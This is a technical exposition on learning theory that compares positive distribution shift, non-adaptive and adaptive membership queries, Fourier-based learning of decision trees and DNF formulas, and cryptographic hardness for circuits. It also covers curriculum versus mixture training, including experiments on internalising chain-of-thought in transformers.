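With 50 bits, 49 adaptive questions identify the function. A non-adaptive learner, which chooses all its questions in advance, can determine the last gate only from an input whose first 48 bits all have the right values. A list of questions that works for every function of this form therefore needs at least $2^{48}$ entries, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

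This gap concerns exact identification. On uniform inputs, the last gate affects fewer than one input in $10^{14}$, so a learner can ignore it. The example is a monotone read-once formula, which combines variables with AND and OR and uses each variable once. Bshouty (2017) reports in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* that about $d^2$ adaptive queries identify any such formula, but that no method can do it quickly in parallel.

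In Medvedev and colleagues' definition of learning from non-adaptive membership queries (NA-MQ), the learner receives random labelled examples from the target $D$ and the labels of a batch of queries. The batch comes from a distribution that may depend on $D$ and the class, but not on $f$ or any label. The learner must reach the same accuracy as in the PDS inequality. It is deterministic if the batch is always the same and randomised otherwise.

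Non-adaptive queries are useful in practice when tests are slow but many can run at once, as in DNA sequencing, an example Feldman (2007) mentions in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*. The same list of queries can also be used to learn many unknown functions. A random list that must work for all $\ell$ functions may have to be longer by a factor of about $\log \ell$, whereas learning each function adaptively may take $\ell$ times as many queries.

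### From a distribution to a list and back

One direction of the equivalence has a short proof. A learner that can ask queries draws $m$ inputs from $D'$, requests their labels and runs the distribution-shift algorithm on the labelled inputs. The draw does not depend on $f$, so the queries are non-adaptive. Theorem 5.2 of Medvedev and colleagues states this for a fixed $D'$, and the same argument covers R-DS-PAC if the learner first draws $D'$ itself.

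For the converse (Theorem 5.3), let $D'$ be uniform over the questions on a prepared list. The learner waits until every question has appeared among its training examples. With 1,000 questions, $N$ draws miss a particular one with probability about $e^{-N/1000}$. The first few hundred draws are mostly new questions, but on average the last missing question takes 1,000 draws and the full list takes about 7,500. With 99% probability, 11,500 draws are enough. In general, a list of $m$ questions needs on the order of $m(\log m + \log(1/\epsilon))$ examples.

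Label noise increases this number only moderately. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 29,000 draws are enough for a majority vote to answer all 1,000 questions correctly with 99% probability. The vote works because each repetition of a question gets fresh noise. Repetition does not help if an annotator makes the same mistake every time. Feldman also considers this persistent noise. A simple modification makes his algorithm for DNF formulas tolerate it, because the algorithm relies on averages over many inputs.

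The published proof of Theorem 5.3 omits some details, all of which can be filled in. The training examples arrive in random order, so a learner that depends on the order of its list, or on the coin tosses that generated it, has to recover this information. $D'$ can encode it in the frequencies of inputs, as in the code for circuits. This is harmless because the coin tosses contain no information about $f$. The definition also requires a single $D'$ that works for every $\epsilon$, whereas the proof builds a list for one $\epsilon$. Mixing the lists for $\epsilon = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$ with weights $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$ solves this with polynomial overhead. If the learner also uses random examples from $D$, they can go on the list, although that makes the list random.

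### A random list or a fixed one

If the list of queries is always the same, $D'$ is fixed and the class is in D-DS-PAC, whereas a randomly drawn list makes $D'$ random and shows only that the class is in R-DS-PAC. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether any class needs this randomness.

Under these definitions, a counting argument shows that the two notions are nearly equivalent. Suppose that 1,000 bits can describe any function in the class, and that a random list leads the learner to the right function with probability 99%, whatever the function is. Draw 430 independent lists, run the learner on each and take the most common result. For a given $f$, the probability that at least half of the lists fail is below $2^{-1001}$. Since the class has at most $2^{1000}$ functions, some choice of 430 lists works for every function. The uniform distribution over those lists is a $D'$ that does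 not depend on $f$.

Taking a majority vote among the predictors extends the argument to learners that are only approximately right. The argument covers every class whose functions have descriptions of polynomial length, including decision trees and DNF formulas of polynomial size. However, it proves that good lists exist without showing how to find them, so the randomness matters if someone has to construct $D'$ in practice.

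### Finding large Fourier coefficients

The algorithms for decision trees and DNF formulas rely on the Fourier expansion. Every function $f$ from $\{\pm1\}^d$ to $\{\pm1\}$ is a weighted sum of parities,

$$f(x) = \sum_T \hat f(T)\,\chi_T(x),$$

where the Fourier coefficient $\hat f(T)$ is the average of $f(x)\chi_T(x)$ over uniform inputs. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 16 of them can have size ¼ or more. With $d = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$ coefficients, and the learner has to find the few large ones.

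Bshouty describes an adaptive method by Kushilevitz and Mansour, in which each step depends on the results of the previous one. The method estimates the sum of squares over all sets $T$ that contain the first coordinate, and over all sets that do not. It then drops any group whose sum is zero, splits the rest by the second coordinate, and continues in the same way.

Feldman's method, which builds on work by Levin and by Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, fixes all questions in advance. For $d = 50$ and coefficients of size at least ¼, it works like this:

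1. Draw 16 random inputs and multiply them coordinate by coordinate in every combination. This gives a table of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ inputs.
2. For each of the 50 coordinates, make a copy of the table in which that coordinate is flipped in every input.
3. Request the labels for all 51 tables, which takes about 3.3 million queries.

The products make it possible to test all parities together. Because $\chi_T(xy) = \chi_T(x)\chi_T(y)$, a parity's values on the 16 original inputs determine its values on the whole table. The $10^{15}$ parities therefore fall into 65,536 groups whose members are identical on the table. A fast Fourier transform computes the correlation of every group with the labels in about a million operations. Any two different products with at least one factor each are independent, which is enough to make the estimate of a given large coefficient accurate in most draws.

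The learner then uses the flipped copies to identify which parity in the group has the large coefficient. Flipping coordinate $i$ reverses the sign of the coefficient $\hat f(T)$ if $i$ belongs to $T$ and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the group contains one large coefficient, the learner finds which of the 50 copies reverse its sign, and the coordinates flipped in those copies make up $T$. It discards candidates whose estimated coefficient is too small or that do not belong to the group, and repeats the procedure with new tables to eliminate accidental matches.

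This step needs a parity algorithm whose queries are fixed in advance, because the same flipped tables are used for all 65,536 groups at once. An adaptive algorithm's follow-up queries would differ between groups.

When $d$ is large and $T$ has at most $k$ elements, Feldman replaces the $d$ single flips with about $k \log d$ random patterns, each of which flips each coordinate with probability $1/(4k)$. Among the patterns that flip coordinate $i$, more than three quarters reverse the sign if $i$ is in $T$, and at most a quarter do so if $i$ is not. Flips are rare both in these patterns and in the biased half of the training mixture for parities, so the effect of each relevant coordinate can be detected separately.

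### Decision trees and sparse functions

A decision tree tests one coordinate at each node and outputs a label at each leaf. A tree of depth $t$ has at most $2^t$ leaves, and each leaf contributes to the coefficients of at most $2^t$ parities. The tree therefore has at most $4^t$ non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of size at least $2^{-t}$. For $d = 64$ and depth $\log_2 d = 6$, it has at most 4,096 non-zero coefficients, each of size at least 1/64.

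Bshouty describes a randomised non-adaptive algorithm that finds all the coefficients using on the order of $t^3\,4^t \log^2 d$ queries, which is polynomial in $d$ for trees of logarithmic depth. These coefficients determine $f$, so the learner is accurate on every target distribution. By Theorem 5.3, these trees are R-DS-PAC learnable, including with label noise.

Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether a fixed $D'$ is enough for these trees, and ask whether non-adaptive queries can learn sparse functions, those with at most $s$ non-zero Fourier coefficients, in time polynomial in $d$ and $s$. An older result settles both questions for arbitrary algorithms. *Nearly Optimal Deterministic Algorithm for Sparse Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (Cheraghchi and Indyk, 2015) gives a deterministic algorithm with a fixed list of queries that runs in time $s^{1+\alpha}$ times a polynomial in $d$, for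 any constant $\alpha > 0$. Its error is at most a constant times the total size of the coefficients outside the $s$ largest. That total is zero for an $s$-sparse function, so the algorithm recovers it exactly.

Sparse functions are therefore D-DS-PAC learnable for every target distribution, with an explicit $D'$. A parity has one non-zero coefficient, a $k$-junta has at most $2^k$, and a tree of depth $t$ has at most $4^t$, so a single list for a large enough $s$ covers all three classes. Bshouty's survey also describes finding a deterministic non-adaptive algorithm for trees as open, but that problem has a stronger requirement, that the number of queries grow only polynomially with $\log d$.

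### DNF formulas

The ANDs in a DNF formula are its terms, and they may include negated variables. Such a formula can have too many non-zero coefficients for the learner to recover it by listing them all, but if it has $s$ terms, at least one coefficient has size $1/(2s+1)$ or more. This is because each AND is a combination of parities, so a function built from few ANDs must correlate with some parity. For example, $\tfrac14(1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2)$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2 = +1$ and 0 otherwise.

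For $s = 10$, the best parity or its negation is right on at least 52.4% of uniform inputs. Boosting turns such weak predictors into an accurate one. At each stage, the learner gives more weight to inputs that the earlier parities mislabelled and finds a parity that correlates with the reweighted function. The final predictor takes a majority vote. The learner reweights the inputs after receiving their labels, so the inputs can still be drawn in advance.

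Each stage needs its own tables, because the new weights depend on the answers to earlier queries. Feldman points out that a previous paper overlooked this and claimed too few queries. His algorithm uses $s^4 \log^2 d/\epsilon$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time about $d s^4/\epsilon$. DNF formulas are therefore R-DS-PAC learnable when the target distribution is uniform.

As far as anyone knows, the advantage over matched training is substantial. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) cites a method by Verbeurgt that learns from random uniform examples in time $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$. With $d = 50$, $s = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about $10^{17}$ steps if the constant in the exponent is 1. The uniform target makes the problem much easier, because a term with 30 variables is true on only about one input in a billion and the learner can ignore it.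 Under a different target distribution, such terms may be true often. For arbitrary targets, the best algorithm that Medvedev and colleagues cite needs adaptive queries and quasi-polynomial time.

Some subclasses are easier to learn if the learner can choose each query based on earlier answers. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNF formulas, which contain no negations. Starting from an input where the formula is true, the learner switches variables off one at a time and restores a variable whenever the label changes. The variables that remain on form a term. Fixing the queries in advance to switch off each variable separately would not replace this search. For ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR ($x_3$ AND $x_4$), starting from 1111, switching off any one variable leaves one pair intact, so all four answers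 are the same.

### Random walks

Random walks, a special case of R-DS-PAC, are also non-adaptive lists of queries, because their steps do not depend on the labels. For uniform target distributions, Medvedev and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Bshouty, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio that covers DNF formulas and decision trees and also allows label noise.

Walks are a weaker source of data than a list of inputs that the learner designs. Feldman's tables allow a learner to learn a function of a few variables from a number of examples that grows only with $\log d$. Walks don't allow this, because a walk takes on the order of $d$ steps to flip a particular coordinate. But the results for walks require less of the data supplier, who only has to keep successive inputs close to each other.

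### Circuits that resist every question

Some classes remain hard to learn even if the learner chooses every input based on the answers so far. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993), Kharitonov proved this for several kinds of circuits by building a pseudorandom sequence into the labels.

The sequence comes from repeatedly squaring a number modulo $N$, where $N$ is the product of two large primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The starting number is itself a square, and the output is the last binary digit of each number. For a small example, take $N = 19 \times 23 = 437$ and start from 4. The numbers are 4, 16, 256, 423, 196, 397, 289 and 54, and the output is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. If factoring such numbers $N$ is hard, no efficient test can distinguish a polynomially long stretch of the output from coin tosses.

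In Kharitonov's class, the input is a position in the sequence and the label is the bit at that position. The learner knows neither $N$ nor the starting number. It may ask about any position, but to an efficient learner the answers look like independent coin tosses. If it could predict the bits at positions it hadn't asked about better than chance, one could use it to distinguish the sequence from coin tosses, and hence to factor $N$.

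The sequence also has to be too long to memorise. For a learner that asks at most $d^a$ questions, the proof uses a function whose sequence repeats after $d^{a+c}$ positions. A random input then has probability at most $d^{-c}$ of falling on a position the learner has already seen. A learner that asks more questions could memorise this sequence, but the same class contains functions whose sequences are too long for that learner too.

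Boolean formulas can compute these labels, and so can constant-depth threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. If factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither class is learnable in polynomial time under the uniform distribution, even with adaptive queries. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the same holds for every target distribution except trivial ones, where two random draws coincide so often that memorising labels helps.

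For constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, the proof needs a stronger assumption, because repeated squaring of long numbers does not fit into so few layers. Kharitonov shortens $N$ to about $(\log d)^\gamma$ bits for a large constant $\gamma$. Such numbers are still hard enough to factor if factoring $n$-bit numbers takes at least $2^{n^{\zeta}}$ time for some $\zeta > 0$. Learning circuits of depth $c$ then takes time of order $2^{(\log d)^{\beta c}}$ for a positive constant $\beta$, which is more than any polynomial in $d$ once $c$ is large enough.

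The bound is asymptotic, so the theorem does not show that circuits of any particular practical size are hard. For example, with a million input bits and $\gamma = 2$, $N$ has only about 400 bits, and an ordinary computer can factor it.

An algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan shows that the bound has the right form. In a constant-depth circuit, almost all of the squared Fourier weight is on parities of few coordinates. The learner can estimate the coefficients of these parities from random uniform examples, in time $2^{(\log d)^{\alpha c}}$ for some larger constant $\alpha$. It can therefore learn in quasi-polynomial time without any shift, and under Kharitonov's assumption no choice of queries reduces this to polynomial time.

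It follows that no $D'$ chosen without knowledge of $f$ makes these circuits learnable in polynomial time, since a learner with queries could draw its queries from $D'$. But this argument requires that $D'$ can be sampled efficiently, which the definitions don't guarantee. A batch of inputs from a $D'$ that can't be sampled efficiently could contain information that is hard to compute. To rule this out, we must assume that factoring is also hard for polynomial-size circuits, which can have such information built in. Kharitonov makes this assumption in his theorem for general targets.

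DNF formulas are depth-2 circuits, and Feldman's algorithm learns them under uniform inputs. The limit for constant-depth circuits therefore lies between depth 2 and a larger constant that Kharitonov does not specify.

### The assumptions after 2026

These theorems assume that factoring is hard, so they are not affected by Anthropic's lattice results or the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and would not be affected by a method that breaks keys of a particular size. Undermining the theorem about formulas and threshold circuits would take a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. For constant-depth circuits, a factoring algorithm that runs in time below $2^{n^\zeta}$ for every $\zeta > 0$ would be enough. No published classical algorithm achieves either running time, although the rumours of unpublished attacks that Aaronson mentioned are a reason for some caution.

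Shor's algorithm factors integers in polynomial time on a large enough quantum computer, so the proofs apply only to classical learners. For circuits of unrestricted depth, a much weaker assumption is enough for the same conclusion. Feldman notes that if any one-way function exists, polynomial-size circuits are not learnable from uniform examples, even with membership queries. A fast factoring algorithm would remove one candidate for a one-way function but leave others.

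### The hierarchy of notions

For arbitrary algorithms, the notions form a chain:

$$\text{PAC} \;\subseteq\; \text{D-DS-PAC} \;\subseteq\; \text{R-DS-PAC} = \text{NA-MQ} \;\subseteq\; \text{adaptive MQ}.$$

f-PDS is above all of them for circuits of polynomial size, because $D'$ can then contain the circuit itself. Medvedev and colleagues mark the first and last inclusions as strict, but both separations depend on unproven assumptions. If P equalled NP, a learner could efficiently find a small circuit that fits its examples, and ordinary PAC learning would already cover all circuits of polynomial size.

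Feldman sketches a class that separates adaptive from non-adaptive queries. It consists of circuits that are hard to learn, with some of their labels changed. The labels of 50 designated inputs spell out a 50-bit address, and the labels of the 1,000 inputs starting at that address store a 1,000-bit description of the circuit. An adaptive learner can read the address and then the description, using 1,050 queries. A non-adaptive learner has to guess where the description is, and even with a billion queries, its chance of hitting any part of a randomly placed description is below one in a thousand.

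The adaptive learner needs only two batches of questions here, so its advantage comes from reacting to the answers once. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) calls such a learner two-round adaptive. In terms of distribution shift, the second batch would require a new $D'$, chosen after seeing the labels from the first.

| Comparison | Is the second notion more powerful? |
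|---|---|
| PAC and D-DS-PAC | Yes for noisy parities, if they are as hard as conjectured; yes for artificial classes, if one-way functions exist |
| D-DS-PAC and R-DS-PAC | Not for classes with descriptions of polynomial length, by the counting argument; open if $D'$ must be explicit |
| R-DS-PAC and NA-MQ | No, they are equivalent |
| NA-MQ and adaptive MQ | Yes for artificial classes, if one-way functions exist; open for natural classes |
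| Adaptive MQ and f-PDS | Yes for circuits, if one-way functions exist |

Finite automata may be a natural class that a learner can learn with adaptive queries but not with non-adaptive ones. An automaton reads its input one bit at a time and moves between a limited number of states. Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner with adaptive queries can learn automata under every target distribution. Medvedev and colleagues know of no result on whether queries fixed in advance are enough. Angluin's result is close to the limit of what is learnable, since Kharitonov's hardness result also applies to two-way automata, which can move back and forth over the input.

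The next table shows where the main classes fall. "Yes" means that some algorithm runs in polynomial time, assuming, for juntas, that $k$ is about $\log d$. The column for matched training refers to noisy labels.

| Class | Target | Matched training | Fixed $D'$ | Random $D'$ or fixed queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | any | believed hard | yes | yes | yes |
| $k$-juntas | any | believed hard | yes | yes | yes |
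| Trees of depth $\log d$ | any | believed hard | yes | yes | yes |
| Sparse Fourier functions | any | believed hard | yes | yes | yes |
| DNF formulas | uniform | no method known | exists, but not explicit | yes | yes |
| Finite automata | any | believed hard | open | open | yes |
| Feldman's address class | uniform | no, if one-way functions exist | no, same assumption | no, same assumption | yes |
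| Constant-depth circuits | uniform | no, if factoring is hard enough | no, same assumption | no, same assumption | no, same assumption |

### What the equivalence leaves out

The equivalence allows the learner to be any algorithm, so it implies nothing about gradient descent on an ordinary network. The learner in Theorem 5.3 collects the answers to its list of queries and then runs a separate program on them, such as Feldman's comparison of signs across tables. An ordinary network would only fit the listed labels, as with the teaching set for parities.

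A specially constructed network could still run the whole algorithm, because a statistical query with a tolerance well below 1/1,000 can reveal the label of any question on a list of 1,000. Medvedev and colleagues have no theorem or experiment on gradient descent for decision trees and DNF formulas, and ask whether it can learn these classes under any suitable shift.

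## Training in stages compared with training on one mixture

The mixtures for parities all combine different kinds of inputs in random order. An earlier approach trains on one kind after another. Its success suggests a rival explanation, that gradient descent benefits from the order of the data and not from their overall distribution. Curriculum learning is training that moves from easier to harder examples.

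### Biased inputs first, uniform inputs afterwards

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) proved that a two-stage curriculum lets a fully connected two-layer network learn parities for uniform test inputs. The first layer is trained for a single gradient step on biased inputs, and then the second layer is trained on uniform inputs. The proof needs a learning rate that grows without limit as $d$ increases, because the first layer is trained for only one step. It does not compare the curriculum with training on the same data in random order, so it does not show whether the order matters or whether including biased inputs is enough.

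*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* compares training in stages with training on one mixture. Abbe and colleagues gave both methods the same examples, in which a small share $\rho$ of the inputs have coordinates of mean $\mu$ and the rest are uniform. Standard training draws its batches from all the examples. The curriculum trains the first layer only on inputs with few −1s, then trains the second layer on all the examples. Selecting those inputs is easy because, with $d = 100$ and $\mu = 0.98$, a biased input contains one −1 on average and a uniform input contains 50, and the rule accepts inputs with at most 25.

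For a constant support size $k$ and $\rho$ below about $d^{-1/2}$, the curriculum reaches any fixed accuracy in about $d$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, with learning rates that stay bounded. For standard training with a little noise in each gradient, the accuracy after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{TPA}{\tau}\left(\binom{d}{k}^{-1} + C_k\,\rho^2\mu^{4k} + \frac1B\right)^{1/2},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $A$ the largest gradient allowed, $\tau$ the noise level, $B$ the batch size and $C_k$ a constant. The middle term limits how much the biased inputs can contribute. If $P$ is about $d$, $\tau$ is about $1/d$ and $\rho = d^{-4}$, standard training needs on the order of $d^2$ steps. At $d = 100$ that is ten thousand steps compared with a hundred, ignoring constants. (The published condition is $k \geq 6$, but the first term is small enough for this conclusion only if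 $k \geq 8$.)

This is an extreme case. At $d = 100$, $\rho = d^{-4}$ means that one input in a hundred million is biased, so collecting a hundred biased inputs takes ten billion examples. The negative result also applies only to batches of at least about $1/\rho^2$ examples, which here is $10^{16}$. It bounds the number of training steps, and Abbe and colleagues give no corresponding lower bound on the number of examples.

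Their experiments are closer to practice. A network with four hidden layers learned a parity of five out of 100 coordinates, with $\rho$ between 0.0001 and 0.5. With the curriculum, the number of steps did not depend on $\rho$, while standard training needed more steps as $\rho$ fell. At $\rho = 0.5$, the share that Medvedev and colleagues use, the curriculum was harmful. Perhaps a network trained first on only biased inputs learns a low-degree function that it must later unlearn.

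The benefit was also uneven for sums of two parities. For $x_1\cdots x_5 + \tfrac12 x_6\cdots x_{11}$, the curriculum helped only with the first product, and for $\tfrac12(x_1x_2 + x_1\cdots x_6)$ it hardly helped.

### Order or proportions

When a learner finds the support by averaging, a curriculum saves more examples the smaller the biased share is. For $d = 50$ and $k = 25$, about 85,000 examples are enough if all of them are biased. If only a share $\rho$ is biased, averaging over all the data shrinks the gap between relevant and irrelevant coordinates by a factor of $\rho$, so the learner needs about $85{,}000/\rho^2$ examples. If it selects the biased inputs before averaging, it needs about $85{,}000/\rho$.

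| Biased share | Examples if the learner averages over everything | Examples if it selects the biased inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| 10% | 8.5 million | 850,000 |
| 1% | 850 million | 8.5 million |

In this calculation, the curriculum's advantage comes from keeping uniform inputs out of the averages. A designer who can choose the proportions gets most of the same advantage by adding biased inputs. Medvedev and colleagues argue that the essential factor is the overall training distribution, not the order. Their unordered half-and-half mixture works where uniform inputs alone and biased inputs alone both fail, so order is unnecessary in that case. This is compatible with the theorem of Abbe and colleagues, which assumes a fixed set of data, whereas positive distribution shift allows the designer to change the data.

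The order of a curriculum planned in advance makes little difference to an unrestricted algorithm. If the algorithm knows the distribution used in each stage, it can calculate the probability that an input from the mixture came from each stage, as the algorithm that learns juntas from a fixed mixture of biases does. Assigning each input to a stage at random with these probabilities gives every stage independent draws from its own distribution, so the algorithm recovers the curriculum without discarding any data. This argument does not apply when the stages depend on the unknown function. Ordinary networks do not sort inputs this way, so whether a mixture can replace a curriculum for them is mostly an empirical question.

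### Partial parities as hints

*Learning through Internalization*, by Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), reports a direct test. Medvedev and Srebro, who helped to formulate the claim about overall distributions, are among its authors. The experiment adds hints to the input. The hint $z_t$ is the parity of the first $t$ relevant coordinates, and a support of size $k$ has $k - 1$ hints. The curriculum starts with all of them and removes the longest remaining one at each stage. With the support $\{1, 2, 3, 4\}$, the stages are these:

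| Hints available | Shortest product that equals the noiseless label |
|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | $z_3x_4$ |
| $z_1, z_2$ | $z_2x_3x_4$ |
| $z_1$ | $z_1x_2x_3x_4$ |
| none | $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ |

The network begins with a parity of two coordinates, which is easy to learn, and the parity grows by one coordinate at a time.

The experiment used $d = 25$ and $k = 12$, which gives 11 hints and 12 stages. Each label was wrong with probability 0.1, but the hints were always correct. Random signs took the place of removed hints. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units in three ways, each with 600,000 steps and batches of 64 new examples:

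- Direct training never provided useful hints.
- The curriculum went through the 12 stages in order, with 50,000 steps for each.
- The mixture chose one of the 12 stages at random for every batch.

Direct training failed to learn the parity from 38.4 million examples without hints. The curriculum and the mixture each included only about 3.2 million such examples, but both succeeded when tested without hints. Their success therefore came from the examples with hints.

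The mixture may work because the network learns from the easier batches first. It can learn from batches with many hints straight away, and this may make batches with fewer hints easier to learn from. The experiment measured accuracy only without hints, so it does not show whether learning happened in this order.

These results cover one problem size, with three runs per method. There are only 5.2 million possible supports of 12 out of 25 coordinates, so a computer could find the right one by trying them all. The failure of direct training therefore shows a limit of gradient descent rather than of all methods.

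### A definition that allows hints

Positive distribution shift, as Medvedev and colleagues define it, changes only how often each input occurs. Hints change the inputs themselves, from 25 coordinates to 36, so this is no longer pure covariate shift. Tsilivis and colleagues generalise the definition with three additional objects:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hint experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal C$ | the space of training inputs, which may contain extra information | vectors of 36 coordinates |
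| $\pi$ | a map from each training input to the original input | keeps the first 25 coordinates |
| $\mathrm{Tr}_b$ | a procedure that turns the trained model into a predictor for original inputs, with a budget $b$ for computation at test time | deletes the weights attached to the hints |

The training set $S$ consists of draws from a distribution $D'_{\mathcal C}$ on $\mathcal C$, and the label of a training input $c$ is $f(\pi(c))$. Learning succeeds if

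$$\mathbb E\left[L_{D,f}\big(\mathrm{Tr}_b(A(S))\big)\right] \leq L_{D,f}(H) + \epsilon .$$

If $\mathcal C$ is the original input space and both maps are the identity, this reduces to the earlier definition. The rule from original input to label is still the same in training and testing. Because the hints depend on $f$, the experiment is a generalised form of f-PDS.

The problem of leaked answers therefore returns. The product of two neighbouring hints, $z_{t-1}z_t$, always equals one relevant coordinate and matches any other coordinate only half the time. A program that compared these products with the coordinates could identify 11 of the 12 relevant coordinates from 15 examples with 99% probability, without using the labels. An ordinary network does not make these comparisons explicitly, and not every leak helps it. For example, if the only hint were the correct label, the network could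 copy it and would be no better prepared for inputs without the hint.

Anyone who can supply these hints must know the support, and so can already compute the parity. Tsilivis and colleagues note that a similar scheme exists for any computable function, with the outputs of a circuit's gates as hints, but this requires having the circuit. That requirement matters less if the aim is a faster system, as when developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A system can also produce its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, trained its network to match the move probabilities found by a slower tree search that used the same network.

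### Counting modulo $n$

In their main experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues use transformers, the networks behind language models, which write their output one symbol at a time. The task is to add a sequence of numbers modulo $n$. For example, starting from 0, the inputs 3, 4, 1, 2 give the running totals 3, 2, 3, 0 modulo 5. These totals serve as a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

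| Training method | What the model learns to write in this example |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0 |
| Full chain of thought | 3, 2, 3, 0 |
| Removing steps from the left | 3, 2, 3, 0, then 2, 3, 0, then 3, 0, and finally 0 |
| Removing steps from the right | 3, 2, 3, 0, then 3, 2, 0, then 3, 0, and finally 0 |
| Mixture | chains of all these lengths in random order, with a symbol in the input that gives the length |

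Both ways of removing steps are meant to get the network to do the calculation without writing it out, which is called internalisation. A run counted as a success if more than 95% of its final answers were correct. The main comparison used 30 runs for each combination of task and sequence length, and almost every run either learned the task well or stayed at chance accuracy.

Direct training failed, but training with the full chain succeeded, and the success rate fell little or not at all when test inputs came from a different distribution. Removing steps from the left of the chain often produced a network that answered correctly without writing any steps. For counting modulo 3, 5 and 7, this happened in about a third of the runs. Removing steps from the right failed every time on those three tasks.

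Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that removal from the right fails because the place where the model must combine several inputs changes at every stage. With removal from the left, that place is always the first number the model writes. The order and form of the stages can therefore determine whether a curriculum works.

Success also depended on $n$. Counting modulo 11 or 13 was harder to internalise than counting modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this is because a total modulo 15 can be computed from separate totals modulo 3 and modulo 5, which takes a smaller network. That does not explain the result for 16, which is a power of a single prime and cannot be split this way.

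### What the network loses with the steps

Internalised networks did much worse than chain-of-thought networks when the input distribution changed. In the runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed stage by stage, accuracy on shifted inputs fell further as they removed more chain-of-thought steps. The shifted inputs contained more large numbers. For counting modulo 3, each number was the count of heads in two tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

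With a full chain, each step adds two numbers smaller than $n$. There are only $n^2$ such cases, and all of them appear many times in training. Without the chain, the network must process the whole sequence at once. Suppose it adds up 25 numbers before reducing the total modulo 3. More than half of the shifted sequences have a total of 40 or more, but fewer than one in 5,000 of the uniform training sequences do. In that case, the network has trained on few examples with the totals that are common in the test. This calculation fits the hypothesis of Tsilivis and colleagues that it is hard for the network to learn a reliable rule for many inputs from uniform sequences.

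Training on the mixture produced a single model that could answer directly or write out the full chain, depending on the length symbol. Writing out the steps improved its accuracy on shifted inputs, but the model trained with the curriculum showed no such improvement. This is probably because the curriculum ends with a long period of training on direct answers, during which the network can lose the ability to do single steps, whereas the mixture includes all lengths until the end. Only the mixture-trained model had a length symbol, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training schedule.

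That symbol also identifies the correct kind of output, which in a curriculum depends on the current stage. After the inputs 3, 4, 1, 2, the correct first output is 3 for a full chain and 0 for a direct answer, so a mixture without the symbol would have conflicting targets for identical inputs. With the symbol, one function gives the correct output for every training input, as positive distribution shift requires. The target distribution consists of inputs in which the symbol indicates the shortest answer.

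### A theorem about internalising parities

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that removing steps in stages works for parities in a simplified transformer. The inputs are uniform on $\{0,1\}^d$, the labels have no noise, and the steps are again the partial parities $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The model has one layer and computes

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_j W_j a_j\Big),$$

where the $a_j$ are the symbols written so far and the $W_j$ are weights for the current position. The function $\sigma$ is 0 at even whole numbers, 1 at odd ones, and linear in between. Training has $k$ stages, each with about $d$ gradient steps on a new batch of order $d^3$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. At the end of each stage, the algorithm rounds all weights to whole numbers. With high probability, the final network gives the correct parity for every input in a single step.

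In the proof, the network learns one relevant coordinate per stage. When stage $t$ begins, the network's first output is $z_{t-1}$, the parity of $t - 1$ relevant coordinates. Its new target is $z_t$, so it is wrong exactly when the next relevant coordinate is 1. Because $\sigma$ is linear between whole numbers, correcting this error is a linear regression problem whose solution changes only the missing coordinate's weight, from 0 to −1. After the last stage, the weights are −1 on the support and 0 elsewhere. Training on the full parity from the start would give no such signal, because no single coordinate is correlated with it.

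The theorem cannot show the loss of accuracy on shifted inputs, because $\sigma$ already computes parities correctly for every whole number. The network only has to find the right coordinates to be correct under any distribution. The transformers in the experiments also had to learn the arithmetic, and Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main cause of the loss.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave a related proof a month before the proof above, which is described as the first of its kind. In the earlier paper, the steps form a tree. For eight relevant coordinates, the model first computes the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, and then of all eight. The curriculum removes one level of the tree at a time, so it needs $\log_2 k$ stages instead of $k$, and a separate layer of the transformer learns each level.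 This paper also fixes the function that combines two values, so its theorem has the same limitation. Both proofs assume that each stage starts from the previous stage's success, and neither covers training on a mixture.

### When a mixture can replace a curriculum

The experiments support the claim that gradient descent can often do without an order if the designer is free to set the proportions and all stages have consistent labels. According to Tsilivis and colleagues, Medvedev and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a single distribution can replace a curriculum. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from parities and from counting, which is closely related. (Counting modulo 2 is the parity of the whole input.)

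The curriculum that removes steps from the right failed on all three tasks in the comparison, and it would be informative to train on a mixture of its stages instead. If that worked, the order alone would have caused the failure, but if it failed too, the problem would be the stages themselves.

A mixture is also harder to arrange when easy examples are scarce. If 1% of a million examples are biased, raising the biased share to half without discarding anything means using each biased example about a hundred times. A curriculum can instead use each one once, at the beginning. The experiments that favour mixtures draw new examples at every step, so they do not measure how much this repetition hurts training.

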